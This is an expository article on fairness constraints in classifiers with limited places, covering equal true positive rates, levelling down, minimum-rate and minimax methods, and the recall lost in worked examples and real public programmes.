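With smooth risks, the first ten points off the gap cost 0.4 cases and the last ten cost 3.6. If t_A and t_B are the two groups' thresholds at some stage, the price of narrowing the gap a little further is

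(t_A − t_B) ÷ (t_A/P_A + t_B/P_B).

The numerator of this fraction is the number of detections a swap loses, and the denominator is the amount by which the swap narrows the gap. At the common threshold the numerator is zero, so the first reductions in the gap lose almost no detections. The fraction also equals λ, which follows from rearranging the two threshold formulas. In the smooth example, λ must be 8 to narrow the gap to 40 points, 20 to narrow it to 25 points, and 40 to close it.

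The trade-off curve shows the best recall attainable at each size of gap. Zeng and colleagues prove that the equivalent curve for the error rate is convex, meaning that each further equal reduction in the gap raises the error rate by at least as much as the one before. The reason also applies to recall. A programme could choose between two lists of the same length by tossing a coin, and its expected detections and gap would then be halfway between those of the two lists. The best list for that middle gap must do at least as well, so the recall curve can't fall below a straight line between any two of its points. In the original example, the curve is a straight line.

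Recall jumps at λ = 20 because the trade-off curve has a straight stretch. For any λ below 20, no swap is worth making, and for any λ just above 20, all 100 are. At exactly 20, every number of swaps scores the same. A developer who wanted a gap of 25 points could get it by making 50 swaps but not by tuning λ, so an explicit limit on the gap would work better.

Tied scores cause a second difficulty. To make 50 swaps, the programme has to drop half of the 100 people in group A with a risk of 30%, and their scores give no basis for choosing which half. The equal list has the same problem, with only 100 places for the 200 people in B at 20%. Zeng and colleagues show that in such cases the best rule has to be partly random. Sharma and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that no block of people shares a score between 0 and 1. That assumption suits a model with many continuous inputs, but not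 a ten-point scale like COMPAS.

### When recall rises instead

The proof that recall can't rise requires that the number of places stays the same, the scores are right, and the developer finds the best list at each weight. Recall can go up when any of these conditions fails.

In the first case, a programme has no limit on places but counts each one it fills as a loss of 0.21 detections. Without a penalty, it flags everyone whose risk is above 21%, the same 300 people as before. At λ = 10, the threshold falls to 19.1% in group B and rises to 23.3% in group A. The programme still flags everyone it flagged in A, and it now also flags the 200 people in B whose risk is 20%. It finds 170 cases, so recall rises from 65% to 85%, and the gap shrinks from 50 points to 10.

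The penalty increases false positives from 170 to 330. In this setting, it can't raise the value of the programme net of its places, which falls from 130 − 0.21 × 300 = 67 to 170 − 0.21 × 500 = 65. Reporting only recall and the gap would make the penalty seem to have no downside.

Recall can still fall when the programme is free to add places. At a price of 0.25 and a λ of 20, the thresholds are 31.3% in A and 20.8% in B. The programme drops the 100 people in A whose risk is 30% and adds nobody in B, so recall falls to 50%. Whether recall rises or falls depends on how many people in each group have risks near the moving thresholds.

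A penalty can also raise recall when the scores are wrong. Suppose the training records missed half the cases among the 200 people in B with a score of 20%, so their real risk is 40%. Group B then has 140 true cases rather than 100, and the common threshold finds 130 of the 240 real cases, or 54%. If the penalty moves 100 places from the people in A at 30% to these people in B, the programme finds 140 cases, or 58%. Anyone who checked the change against the same faulty records would see detections fall from 130 to 120 and conclude that the penalty had lowered recall.

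*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) proves a stronger result under conditions that Blum and Stangl set out earlier. In this setting, everyone's true risk is either low or high, so any threshold between the two gives the right decisions. Bias in the training data can push one group's threshold out of that range. If the bias is not too severe, requiring equal opportunity on the biased data brings the threshold back and recovers the classifier that would be best on unbiased data. The result depends heavily on the separation between low and high risks, which few real risk scores have.

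Calibrated scores can still be poor. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe two groups in which 20% of people reoffend. A court uses prior arrests to separate Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores such information for white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but a threshold of 30% flags no white defendants. A single threshold is still the best rule for those scores, but a better model of white defendants' risk could both find more people who would reoffend and narrow the gap in true positive rates.

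A model may also rank people badly within a group. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) describes a worst case, which it does not consider typical, where a classifier ranks a group's only true case below every non-case in the group. The classifier then has to flag the whole group before recall there rises above zero. Milder versions are plausible where a model was trained mostly on data from another group. A penalty that leads such a model to use information it had underused can raise recall and narrow the gap. In that case, the original model was below the trade-off curve, and better training could have gained some of the same recall without the penalty.

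*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) supports the case for improving the model first. It shows that, for models whose average prediction matches the overall base rate, a weighted sum of several kinds of unfairness falls as accuracy rises. A change that leaves accuracy the same can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another. Because the identity applies to the sum, a more accurate model could still have a wider TPR gap.

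### The extra cost of not knowing the group

A model that leaves out group membership, as the kidney model does, can't apply a different threshold to each group. Leaving it out may not make the predictions worse. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained a model on 3,377 defendants from Broward County, Florida, adding race did not improve how well it ranked them. The omission becomes a disadvantage once the developer wants a smaller gap, because the model then has to estimate group membership from other features.

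Suppose q is the probability that a true case with a given set of features belongs to group A. Flagging someone with those features and risk p adds pq ÷ P_A to A's TPR on average, and p(1 − q) ÷ P_B to B's. The penalised rule becomes

p × (1 − λ × [q/P_A − (1 − q)/P_B]) > μ.

If the features reveal the group completely, q is 1 or 0 and this rule reduces to the earlier pair. If each group has the same number of cases and q is one half, the penalty does not affect that person. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, interpret the term in square brackets, scaled by risk, as a prediction of the group. Its sign gives the predicted group, and its size reflects the confidence in that prediction.

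Narrowing the gap loses more detections when guesses about group membership are uncertain. Moving a place from someone at 30% risk who looks like a member of A to someone at 20% who looks like a member of B still loses 0.1 detections. But if the guess is right for 80% of true cases, the gap narrows by only 0.3 points instead of 0.5, because some of the places come from members of B or go to members of A. The loss per point therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.33 detections. At 60% accuracy, it reaches one detection per point.

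Hou and Zhang show that the weight needed to enforce a limit on the gap depends on whether the classifier has access to group membership. If it does, the weight stays below a fixed bound even as the limit approaches zero. If it doesn't, the weight for some populations grows in proportion to one divided by the limit, so halving the permitted gap doubles the weight. A large weight also magnifies errors from estimating the rule on limited data. If the limit is too strict for the amount of data, no method that guarantees the limit can also guarantee accuracy close to the best possible.

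Menon and Williamson attribute the loss to how closely predictions of the outcome align with predictions of the group. If the features that signal high risk also signal membership of group A, lowering the scores of people who look like A means giving less weight to the features that help find cases. If the features don't help predict which group a true case belongs to, a group-blind classifier finds the same share of cases in both groups, so there is no gap to close.

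Lipton and colleagues illustrate the distortion with invented hiring data. Past employers hired on years of experience alone, and men had more experience on average. A classifier trained to equalise hiring rates without seeing applicants' sex used hair length instead. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years' experience and favoured some long-haired men with much less. Separate thresholds for men and women would still have ranked applicants of the same sex by experience.

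They found a similar pattern in about 9,000 applications to a master's programme, where they had relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected to simulate discrimination. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. The group-blind method changed 43 decisions in the test data from admission to rejection, and five of those applicants were women whose records resembled men's. It could raise women's admission rate to at most 77.6% of men's. Separate thresholds for men and women raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to about 100% when accuracy was allowed to fall by less than one percentage point.

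Those experiments equalise selection rates, and Lipton and colleagues caution that their results don't directly apply to equal opportunity. But under equal opportunity too, the best rule that uses group membership finds at least as many cases as the best group-blind rule with the same gap and number of places, because a decision-maker who knows everyone's group can always ignore it and use the group-blind rule.

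## When is the gap closed by missing more people?

The gap in true positive rates is zero whenever two groups have the same rate, whether that rate is high or low. In the two-group example, a single threshold finds 90% of the cases in group A and 40% of those in group B. The programme could level up by flagging more people in B until it finds 90% of cases there too. It could also level down by flagging fewer people in A until it finds only 40% of cases there, which changes nothing for B.

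### Three lists with no gap

| | TPR in A | TPR in B | People flagged | Cases found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 90% | 40% | 300 | 130 | 170 | 88.0% |
| Levelling down | 40% | 40% | 167 | 80 | 87 | 89.7% |
| Moving places from A to B | 60% | 60% | 300 | 120 | 180 | 87.0% |
| Levelling up | 90% | 90% | 850 | 180 | 670 | 65.5% |

The programme can level down by dropping 133 people in A: all 100 whose risk is 30% and a third of those whose risk is 60%. It then misses 50 more cases, which lowers overall recall from 65% to 40%, and nobody in B benefits. It can instead level up by adding 550 people in B, which raises overall recall to 90%. The first 200 people added include 40 cases, while the other 350, who each have a risk under 3%, include only 10.

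Moving places from group A to group B also reduces detections in A by 30, but it increases detections in B by 20, whereas levelling down leaves 133 places empty. Some transfer of this kind is unavoidable when the number of places is fixed.

A developer who looked only at the gap and at accuracy would choose to close the gap by missing more people, because this also makes the classifier more accurate than the original. A missed case and a false alarm lower accuracy equally, so no longer flagging people whose risk is below 50% raises accuracy on average.

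### Why standard methods settle on a low rate

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, trace levelling down to how most researchers define fairness. The usual aim is to shrink the gap between groups while keeping as much of the original accuracy as possible. This aim doesn't protect any group's performance, so missing more cases in the better-served group counts as progress, just as finding more in the other group does. In their cancer screening example, if a hospital lowers its detection rate for the better-served group, people whose cancers it would have found go undiagnosed, and patients in the other group are no better off.

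The Oxford Internet Institute's *Unfair Fairness*, a website about the same research, uses bail to explain how a developer can end up narrowing a gap by harming one group. If a classifier labels too many low-risk Black defendants as high-risk, the developer can start by changing the least certain of those labels to low-risk. As the changes continue, more of them are mistakes, and accuracy for Black defendants falls. If a gap remains when the developer will accept no further loss of accuracy, the only way left to narrow it is to label more low-risk white defendants as high-risk. Some of them then await trial in jail, which doesn't help Black defendants.

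How far a method levels down depends on the relative weight it gives to missed people and false alarms. Suppose a developer in the two-group example requires a zero gap and then picks the list with the lowest total penalty, where each false alarm adds 1.

| Cost of a missed case | Shared TPR on the best list | People flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 167 | 87 |
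| 3 | 60% | 300 | 180 |
| 10 | 80% | 467 | 307 |
| 20 | 90% | 850 | 670 |

Accuracy treats a missed case as no worse than a false alarm. By that measure the best list is empty, because it is right about the 90% of people who are not cases. A threshold of 25% implies that a missed case is as bad as three false alarms. A developer who kept that weighting while closing the gap would move places on the list from A to B and would not level down. Much of the damage therefore comes from pairing a gap measure with the wrong measure of error, and developers can avoid it by stating how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

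A developer can also detect levelling down from the training weights. Once a penalty is heavy enough to give group A's true cases a negative weight or to label them as healthy, as happened in the clinic, training rewards the model for missing sick people in group A.

### What tests on images and text found

Mittelstadt and colleagues' evidence includes tests of fairness toolkits and an earlier computer vision study, *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), in which Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues applied existing fairness methods to image classifiers. With many of the methods, the gaps narrowed because performance fell in every group, including the worst-off, and fell most in the group that had started out best.

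Their explanation is that researchers designed most of these methods for simple models. A simple model can't fit every group well at once, so fitting one group less closely can improve its fit to another. A deep network can fit nearly all its training examples in every group, and its errors come from failing to generalise to new images, so fitting one group less closely doesn't help the others. Of the methods they tested, only their own, which adaptively augments the training data, improved performance for the disadvantaged groups.

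*Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary training with four fairness methods for groups defined by several characteristics at once, such as sex, race, age and income. The four tasks were detecting smiles in 202,599 photographs of faces, detecting hate speech in tweets, and predicting numeracy and anxiety from 8,502 written responses. The effects varied, as the numeracy results show.

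| Training method | Highest group TPR | Lowest group TPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87% | 61% | 68% |
| FairGrad (reweights groups during training) | 88% | 64% | 68% |
| INLP (strips out information about the group) | 84% | 66% | 68% |
| Adversarial (trains against a network that guesses the group) | 81% | 55% | 70% |
| Fair MixUp (trains on blends of examples from different groups) | 81% | 54% | 70% |

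Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate (TPR) and the share of non-cases the model leaves unflagged. With Fair MixUp, it rose by two percentage points while the highest group TPR fell by six points and the lowest by seven. When there are many groups, most people belong to neither the best-served nor the worst-served one, so an overall score can rise even when the model does worse for both.

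Maheshwari and colleagues count a method as levelling down if either the highest or the lowest group rate is worse than under ordinary training. This broad definition includes INLP on the numeracy task, even though the lowest TPR rose by five points there. Their TPR results cover 16 combinations of method and task. The gap between the highest and lowest rates narrowed in ten, and the lowest rate rose in nine of those ten. In four others, both rates fell and the gap did not narrow, so this outright failure was more common than narrowing the gap without raising the lowest rate. Many of the changes were small compared with the variation between training runs, which reached ten points for some group rates.

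Their clearest case of levelling down concerns false positives. On the photographs, FairGrad raised the lowest false positive rate of any group from 8% to 14% and the highest from 36% to 39%. Even so, a standard fairness measure, the logarithm of the ratio between the best and worst groups' performance, improved from 0.36 to 0.34.

The fairness methods also helped less as the groups got smaller. When Maheshwari and colleagues divided the people in the photographs by one characteristic, the best method improved the worst-off group's rate by 26 points over ordinary training. With four characteristics, the improvement was three points. They attribute this to each group having fewer training examples. All their classifiers were small networks on top of BERT or ResNet18, language and image models from the 2010s, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current systems.

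They propose a new measure to detect levelling down. By default, it averages the worst-off group's miss rate and the ratio of the lowest miss rate to the highest. Lower scores count as fairer. In the two-group example, levelling down raises the score from 0.38 to 0.80, as it should. But levelling up also raises it, to 0.55, because the ratio is largest when the groups' miss rates are equal. A developer who relied on this measure would therefore keep the original classifier. The lowest group's TPR is a simpler guide, and it shows both the harm of Fair MixUp and the benefit of INLP on the numeracy task.

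### Setting a minimum rate for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the limit on the gap with a minimum rate constraint. The developer chooses the lowest acceptable performance, for example a TPR of 70%, and requires the classifier to reach it in every group. A classifier can't satisfy this constraint by doing worse on group A.

In the two-group example, if group A's true positive rate stays at 90% while the programme raises group B's from 40% to the minimum, there will be more false alarms.

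| Minimum TPR | People flagged | Cases found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 130 | 170 | 88.0% |
| 60% | 400 | 150 | 250 | 85.0% |
| 70% | 450 | 160 | 290 | 83.5% |
| 80% | 500 | 170 | 330 | 82.0% |
| 90% | 850 | 180 | 670 | 65.5% |

Raising the minimum true positive rate to 80% adds four false alarms for each extra case found. Raising it further adds 34 per case, because the programme has run out of people in B with a middling risk. A programme that stops at 80% still has a gap of ten points, but it finds 40 of the 50 extra cases that levelling up would find, with about a third of the extra false alarms.

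Finland's bowel cancer screening is an example of levelling up. It sets separate thresholds for men and women on the stool test used to decide who has a colonoscopy. A lower threshold for women finds more of their cancers but also sends more healthy women for an unpleasant procedure they didn't need.

A minimum true positive rate limits levelling down but may not prevent it. If software maximises accuracy subject to a minimum of 70%, it will drop most of the people in group A whose risk is 30%, because selecting them lowers expected accuracy. Group A's rate then falls from 90% to 70%, and the programme finds 140 cases instead of 160. The developer can avoid this by giving group A its own minimum of 90% or by maximising something other than accuracy. The number of places also limits which minimums are possible. With 300 places, no list in the example gives both groups a rate above 60%.

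### Training for the worst-off group

Minimax training minimises the largest group error rate, without requiring the groups' error rates to be equal. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) does this with a two-player game like Agarwal and colleagues'. In each round, one player trains a model to minimise a weighted average of the group error rates, and the other then increases the weights of the groups with the highest error rates.

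A minimax classifier never gives any group a higher error rate than the best classifier that equalises error rates. If the equalising classifier gives every group an error rate of g, the largest group error rate under minimax is at most g, so no group does worse. The minimax game also never uses negative group weights, whereas methods that force error rates to be equal generally need them for some groups.

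Diana and colleagues compared minimax training with equalising error rates on COMPAS data for 4,904 people, with groups defined by race and by sex. Minimax training gave group error rates between about 29.5% and 32.5%. Equalising the rates with the same type of classifier gave every group a higher error rate, 38% or 39%. These figures come from the training data and may not hold for new defendants.

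However, minimising the largest overall error rate does not protect recall. In the two-group example, nobody in group B has a risk above 50%, so the classifier with the fewest errors in B flags nobody there. Its error rate in B is 10%, but its TPR there is zero. Applying minimax only to missed cases has the opposite problem, as Diana and colleagues point out, because a classifier that flags everyone misses nobody. In the example, that classifier would produce 1,800 false alarms.

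One version of minimax minimises overall error while capping each group's false negative or false positive rate. Capping the false negative rate at 30% is the same as requiring a TPR of at least 70%, so for a screening programme this version is a minimum rate constraint.

Their experiment capped each group's false positive rate in COMPAS. Without a cap, the highest group rate was about 37%. The overall error rate was 39% with a cap of 5% and 44% with a cap of zero. How well a cap holds for new people depends mainly on the size of the smallest group, because its error rate is the hardest to estimate.

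### Penalising only the shortfall

A developer who prefers a penalty to a constraint can penalise group B's shortfall from a fixed target. The total becomes

detections − λ × max(0, target − TPR_B) − μ × places used.

Group A's true positive rate no longer appears, so lowering it has no benefit. While group B is below the target, its threshold is still μ ÷ (1 + λ/P_B), but group A's threshold stays at μ.

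Suppose the objective deducts 0.25 detections for each place and λ is 20. At these values, the ordinary gap penalty cut overall recall to 50% without adding anyone in B. The shortfall penalty leaves group A's threshold at 25% and lowers group B's to 20.8%. Nobody in B has a risk between 20.8% and 25%, so the list does not change. At λ = 30, with a target of 90%, group B's threshold falls to 19.2%. The programme then adds 200 people in B, of whom 40 are detections and 160 are false alarms. Recall rises to 85%.

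In model training, the equivalent is to give group B's true cases more weight and leave all other weights unchanged. This removes the reward for missing cases in A, but group A can still lose. A simple model used for both groups may fit A less closely as it fits B better. If the number of places is fixed, μ also has to rise as more people in B are listed, and the higher μ pushes some people in A off the list.

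### How a penalty leaves the efficient curve

A classifier is Pareto efficient if no other available classifier does better for one group without doing worse for another. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, tested whether penalised models are Pareto efficient. They trained logistic regressions on three samples of American employment data, with men and women as the groups. They added a penalty for treating similar individuals differently and varied its weight over more than five orders of magnitude. In all three samples, the penalised models moved well away from Pareto efficiency, as other models had a lower average prediction loss for one sex and no higher loss for the other.

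A penalty on the difference between two groups' losses shows how this can happen. Write L_A and L_B for the average losses and w_A and w_B for the groups' shares of the population. While group B has the higher loss, the total is

w_A × L_A + w_B × L_B + λ × (L_B − L_A) = (w_A − λ) × L_A + (w_B + λ) × L_B.

When λ is below w_A, both weights are positive, so the best model is efficient, because any change that lowered one group's loss without raising the other's would lower the total. Once λ exceeds w_A, group A's weight is negative, and doing worse on A can lower the total even if the model does no better on B. Tanji and colleagues' penalty depends on more than the two group losses, so it can produce a model that is not on the curve even at a low weight.

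Their alternative trains on a weighted average of the group losses, with no negative weights. An outer search then looks for the weights whose model scores best on the developer's chosen fairness measure. In experiments with seven fairness measures, this improved the chosen measure compared with other efficient methods, including minimax, without reducing accuracy on test data. The developer gives up the guarantee of a zero gap, since even the fairest model on the efficient curve may still have a gap.

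This kind of efficiency concerns prediction loss, which includes errors on people who are not cases, so a model could lower a group's loss while finding fewer of its true cases. Comparing true positive rates alone doesn't work either, because flagging everyone would beat every other classifier. To test for levelling down, a developer has to hold the number of places or false alarms fixed and check whether both groups' true positive rates could rise. With 300 places available, the list in the two-group example is levelled down, because the programme could fill the 133 empty places and raise both rates from 40% to 60%.

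### Does equality justify missing more people?

Philosophers use levelling down as an objection to egalitarianism. If equality is good in itself, a programme that finds 40% of cases in both groups is in one respect better than one that finds 90% in one group and 40% in the other, even though it is better for nobody. Critics find this absurd and conclude that equality is not good in itself. Egalitarians can reply that they also care how many sick people get treatment, so they can consider the equal programme better in one respect and still reject it overall.

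Another reply, which philosophers call deontic egalitarianism, is that institutions have a duty to treat people equally, and that this includes equal error rates. On this view, a hospital wrongs the patients in group B if it serves them worse without good reason. Defenders of the view don't have to claim that equality improves the world, or that missing more cancers makes anything better.

That answers the objection in its usual form, but it only weakly supports levelling down in practice. Suppose the hospital's model misses cases in B because the hospital collected too little data on those patients. Lowering group A's rate does nothing to correct that neglect. The hospital also has a duty to the 50 more people in A whose illness it now misses.

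People who reject equality as a goal can still favour the worse-served group. If they think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, they have a reason to use a shortfall penalty. If they think everyone is owed a decent level of service, they have a reason to set a minimum rate. Neither view gives them a reason to lower group A's rate when nobody gains from it.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object to levelling down by default, though they don't rule it out in every case. They argue that researchers in the field don't do the measurement, reporting or analysis needed to justify it. They also count harms beyond missed cases, including stigma, loss of solidarity and failure to show people equal concern.

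The case for lowering one group's true positive rate is stronger when flagging one person makes a flag less valuable to others. If flagged applicants go to the front of a queue for housing, flagging fewer people in group A moves people in group B forward, so group B gains something. In cancer screening, missing more cases in group A doesn't help patients in group B.

Maheshwari and colleagues would put more emphasis on relative performance where no group does especially badly, where errors harm each group about equally, or where the law requires similar outcomes. They give the example of the American four-fifths rule for hiring, which treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as evidence of discrimination. Because the rule compares two rates, an employer can meet it either by selecting more people from the less favoured group or by selecting fewer from the favoured one.

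## How large is the loss when places are limited?

When a programme has a fixed number of places, closing the gap in true positive rates may lose almost no detections or nearly all of them. The loss depends on how many places go to different people, and on how much riskier the people who lose places are than the people who gain them.

### Counting the swaps

In *Resource-constrained Fairness*, Goethals and colleagues work out the loss by comparing two lists of the same length, one with the highest scores and one with equal true positive rates. A series of swaps, each removing one person and adding another, turns the highest-scoring list into the equal one. If p is the share of the population who lose a place and b is the base rate, then

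loss in overall recall ≤ p ÷ b.

At worst, a swap replaces a true case with someone who isn't one and loses one detection. In a population of N people, pN swaps can therefore lose at most pN of the bN cases.

Closing the gap in the two-group example takes 100 swaps among 2,000 people, so p is 5%. The base rate is 10%, so the bound allows recall to fall by up to 50 percentage points. It actually falls by five, because each swap loses only 0.1 detections. With calibrated scores, the expected loss is

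p × (average risk of people removed − average risk of people added) ÷ b.

Goethals and colleagues don't intend their bound to be tight, but it shows when the loss must be small, because p can't exceed the share of people who get places, the share who don't, or the share in the smaller group. If a programme has places for 1% of the population and the base rate is 20%, closing the gap can lower recall by at most five percentage points.

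### Why the loss is largest at middling capacity

Goethals and colleagues found that the loss is typically largest at intermediate capacity, near the share of people the model would flag if places were unlimited. When capacity is very low, the list contains few cases, so few can be lost. When it is very high, any reasonably good model's list already includes most of the cases in both groups, and the swaps mostly involve people who aren't cases.

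The two-group example shows roughly this pattern.

| Places | Recall, single threshold | Recall, no gap | Loss (percentage points) | Share of detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0% | 4.8% | 1.2 | 20% |
| 100 | 30.0% | 24.0% | 6.0 | 20% |
| 300 | 65.0% | 60.0% | 5.0 | 8% |
| 500 | 85.0% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 5% |
| 850 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1,900 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 0.2 | 0.2% |

The loss rises and falls unevenly as the number of places grows, because the example has only six levels of risk. With 850 places, recall under the single threshold happens to be 90% in each group, so there is no gap to close. With 1,200 places, there is a gap again, and closing it lowers recall by about two points.

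With 20 places, overall recall falls by 1.2 points, from 6% to 4.8%, so the programme finds a fifth fewer cases than it could. When a small programme's recall starts this low, any drop in points must be small, so the share of detections lost is more informative than the change in recall.

### Average losses in six datasets

Goethals and colleagues measured the loss on four standard tabular datasets about people and two image datasets. They trained boosted decision trees on each table and neural networks on each image dataset. They set a separate threshold for each group using held-out data, then compared the resulting list with the highest-scoring list of the same length. They repeated this at every capacity from 1% to 100% of the population and averaged the losses.

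| Dataset | What counts as a true case | Base rate | Groups | Average recall loss, equal opportunity (points) | Average recall loss, demographic parity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (48,842 people) | Income above $50,000 | 24% | Women, men | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| COMPAS (5,278) | Low risk of reoffending | 52% | African-American defendants, others | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Dutch census (60,420) | High-level occupation | 48% | Women, men | 0.8 | 2.8 |
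| Law school (20,798) | Passing the bar exam | 89% | Non-white students, white students | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| CelebA (202,599 photographs) | Wearing earrings | 21% | Men, women | 1.3 | 6.2 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (16,012 photographs) | Skin cancer | 14% | Darker skin, lighter skin | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Enforcing equal opportunity never reduced recall more than enforcing demographic parity did, and on the earrings task it reduced recall about a fifth as much. Goethals and colleagues explain that equal opportunity usually requires fewer swaps because it allows the list to include more women if more women wear earrings.

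These averages are a poor guide to what any single programme would lose. A list that includes everybody has no gap and no loss, so the longest lists pull the average down. An organisation with places for 5% of people needs to know the loss for a list of that length. Also, only the skin cancer task involves flagging people for a harm. In most of the others, a true case is someone with a good outcome, such as a high income.

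The loss in precision varied greatly with capacity. It was largest at low capacity in four of the datasets, at medium capacity in the Dutch census, and at high capacity in the law school data, where nearly nine in ten students pass. When the list is short, even a large loss in precision has little effect on recall. With places for 1% of people and a base rate of 24%, a ten-point drop in precision lowers overall recall by only 0.4 points.

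To find out what drives the loss, Goethals and colleagues altered the Adult data one property at a time. The loss shrank when they brought the two base rates closer together and when they removed some of the women, the smaller group. It also shrank when they added random noise to everyone's data, because the model did worse for both groups and the difference between them narrowed. When they added noise only to the women's data, the loss grew, much faster under equal opportunity than under demographic parity.

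None of the six original datasets had a large difference of this kind. In each, the models' AUCs for the two groups differed by less than four points. The small average losses therefore come from settings where the models ranked people about equally well in both groups.

### When the model knows much less about one group

Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, analyse the case where a model can pick out high-risk or high-promise people in one group but gives most people in the other group middling scores. Their examples of the second group are patients with poorer medical records and newly appointed academics applying for grants.

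By this definition, an information gap exists if, at every cut-off above some level of risk, a larger share of the well-understood group than of the other group scores above the cut-off. In one simulation with groups of equal size, the group whose scores varied more received more than 80% of the places on a list of the top 1%.

Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that if the base rates are equal, equal opportunity gives the poorly understood group at least as many places per member as the other group. The same share of cases must be found in both groups, and each place in the poorly understood group finds fewer cases, so that group needs more places. In the two-group example, the single threshold gives 200 places to A and 100 to B, while closing the gap gives 100 to A and 200 to B. Equal opportunity is then a stricter requirement than demographic parity, which would give each group 150.

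In an extreme case, equalising true positive rates can cut overall recall from 50% to 1%. Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 people and 100 true cases, and the programme has 100 places. The model identifies every case in A with certainty but cannot distinguish cases from non-cases in B, where everyone has a score of 1%. If the programme gives all its places to A, it finds 100 of the 200 cases, the most possible. To equalise the true positive rates, it has to give 99 places to B and one to A, and it then finds about one case in each group.

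If each group had 100,000 people and still only 100 cases, the equal list would include 0.2 cases on average. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that there is no upper limit on the factor by which the requirement can reduce detections. The drop in recall is limited, however, because recall can't fall below zero.

They also simulated a less extreme gap. Two groups of equal size had the same base rate, about 23 cases per 10,000 people, but the scores varied much more in one group. The programme had places for 1% of people. Without a fairness requirement, every place went to the group with the more varied scores, and the programme found 1.6 cases per 10,000 people. Under equal opportunity, that group got just over a quarter of the places, and the programme found 1.1 cases per 10,000. Overall recall fell from about 7% to 5%, a loss of nearly a third of the detections.

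### A version of equal opportunity with a limit on the loss

Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a weaker standard, achievable equal opportunity. A group's achievable number is how many cases the programme would find if it gave that group every place. The standard requires the programme to find the same fraction of this number in each group. They reason that cases the programme could never have reached shouldn't affect how it divides its places.

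With m groups, the best list under this rule finds at least 1/m of the cases that the best unrestricted list would find. To see why, suppose the programme divides the places equally among the groups and fills each share with that group's riskiest people. Because the riskiest people come first, it finds at least 1/m of the cases it would find in each group if that group had all the places. Added across groups, those all-places totals are at least as large as the best unrestricted list's total, so the equal split finds at least 1/m of that list's cases.

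In the extreme example with 10,000 people in each group, at most 100 cases can be found in A and one in B. Splitting the places equally finds half of each number, or about 50 cases in total, while ordinary equal opportunity finds two. With two groups, the loss can come arbitrarily close to half, so no general guarantee can be better.

Achievable equal opportunity limits the loss by allowing the programme to miss the people in B whom the model can't recognise. The programme meets the standard even though it finds 50% of the cases in A and 0.5% of those in B. If the hospital has poor records on B because it never collected them, the standard treats the result of that neglect as unavoidable. Where the information gap is small, the two standards differ little. In the original two-group example with 300 places, the achievable version finds about 122 cases instead of 120 and leaves an eight-point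 gap in true positive rates.

### Four public programmes

The losses were far smaller in the four real programmes that Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani studied. Three came from their work with governments, and they designed the fourth using public data from DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers ask for donations for classroom projects.

| Programme | Outcome the model predicts | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
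|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | New jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 people | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Safety violation within a year | 43% | 500 properties | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for pupils, El Salvador | Not returning to school next year | 25% | 10,000 pupils | Pupils well above the usual age for their grade, and others |
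| Help with fundraising, DonorsChoose | Project not fully funded within four months | 24% | 1,000 projects | Schools with more and less poverty |

They left the models as they were and changed how many people the programme selected from each group. Using past data, they ranked each group's members by score and recorded, for each person, the share of that group's cases found by that point in the list. They merged the lists in order of this share, lowest first, and took people from the top until the places were filled, which gave the number of places for each group. They then applied those numbers to a later set of people, whose outcomes they had not used in the calculation.

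Before the adjustment, all four programmes had substantial gaps. In Johnson County, recall was 50% higher for white people than for non-white people, and in El Salvador the difference between groups was as much as 250%. The adjustment narrowed the gap in every programme. In a comparison of white and Black people in Johnson County over several years, recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people before the adjustment and about equal after it.

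Precision changed by less than one percentage point in each programme. In one early test in Johnson County, the researchers adjusted every model they had trained, and precision fell by an average of 0.06 points. They found no statistically significant change in any programme. That alone is weak evidence, because they had only five to ten time periods to compare in each, but the estimated changes were also small.

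On a list of fixed length, a change in precision translates directly into a change in overall recall:

overall recall = precision × places ÷ true cases.

About 300,000 pupils were eligible in El Salvador each year, so a base rate of 25% means about 75,000 dropouts. One point of precision on a list of 10,000 is 100 pupils, or 0.13 points of recall. Even a ten-point fall in precision would have lowered recall by only 1.3 points, so the researchers could easily have called the loss "negligible" if they had measured it by recall. The share of detections lost is a better measure. Precision was roughly 50%, so losing one point of precision would mean finding about 2% fewer dropouts.

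In Los Angeles, Rodolfa and colleagues found a slightly larger loss with only 150 places. Equalising recall between racial and ethnic groups lowered precision from 72.7% to 70.7%, so the number of people on the list who returned fell from 109 to 106, a loss of nearly 3%.

### Small groups and trained-in fairness

In Johnson County, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani also tested whether the result depended on the number of places or the size of the groups. At every list length they tried, precision was about the same with and without the adjustment. The gap was harder to control for Hispanic people, who made up only 11% of the population in the data.

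This problem was worst when the researchers chose a separate model for each group. With few Hispanic people to test on, they tended to pick a model that had done well by luck. They then overestimated how many cases each place would find and gave Hispanic people too few places. In an experiment that varied the Hispanic share of the population, separate models worked about as well as one model for everyone once the share was above 20%.

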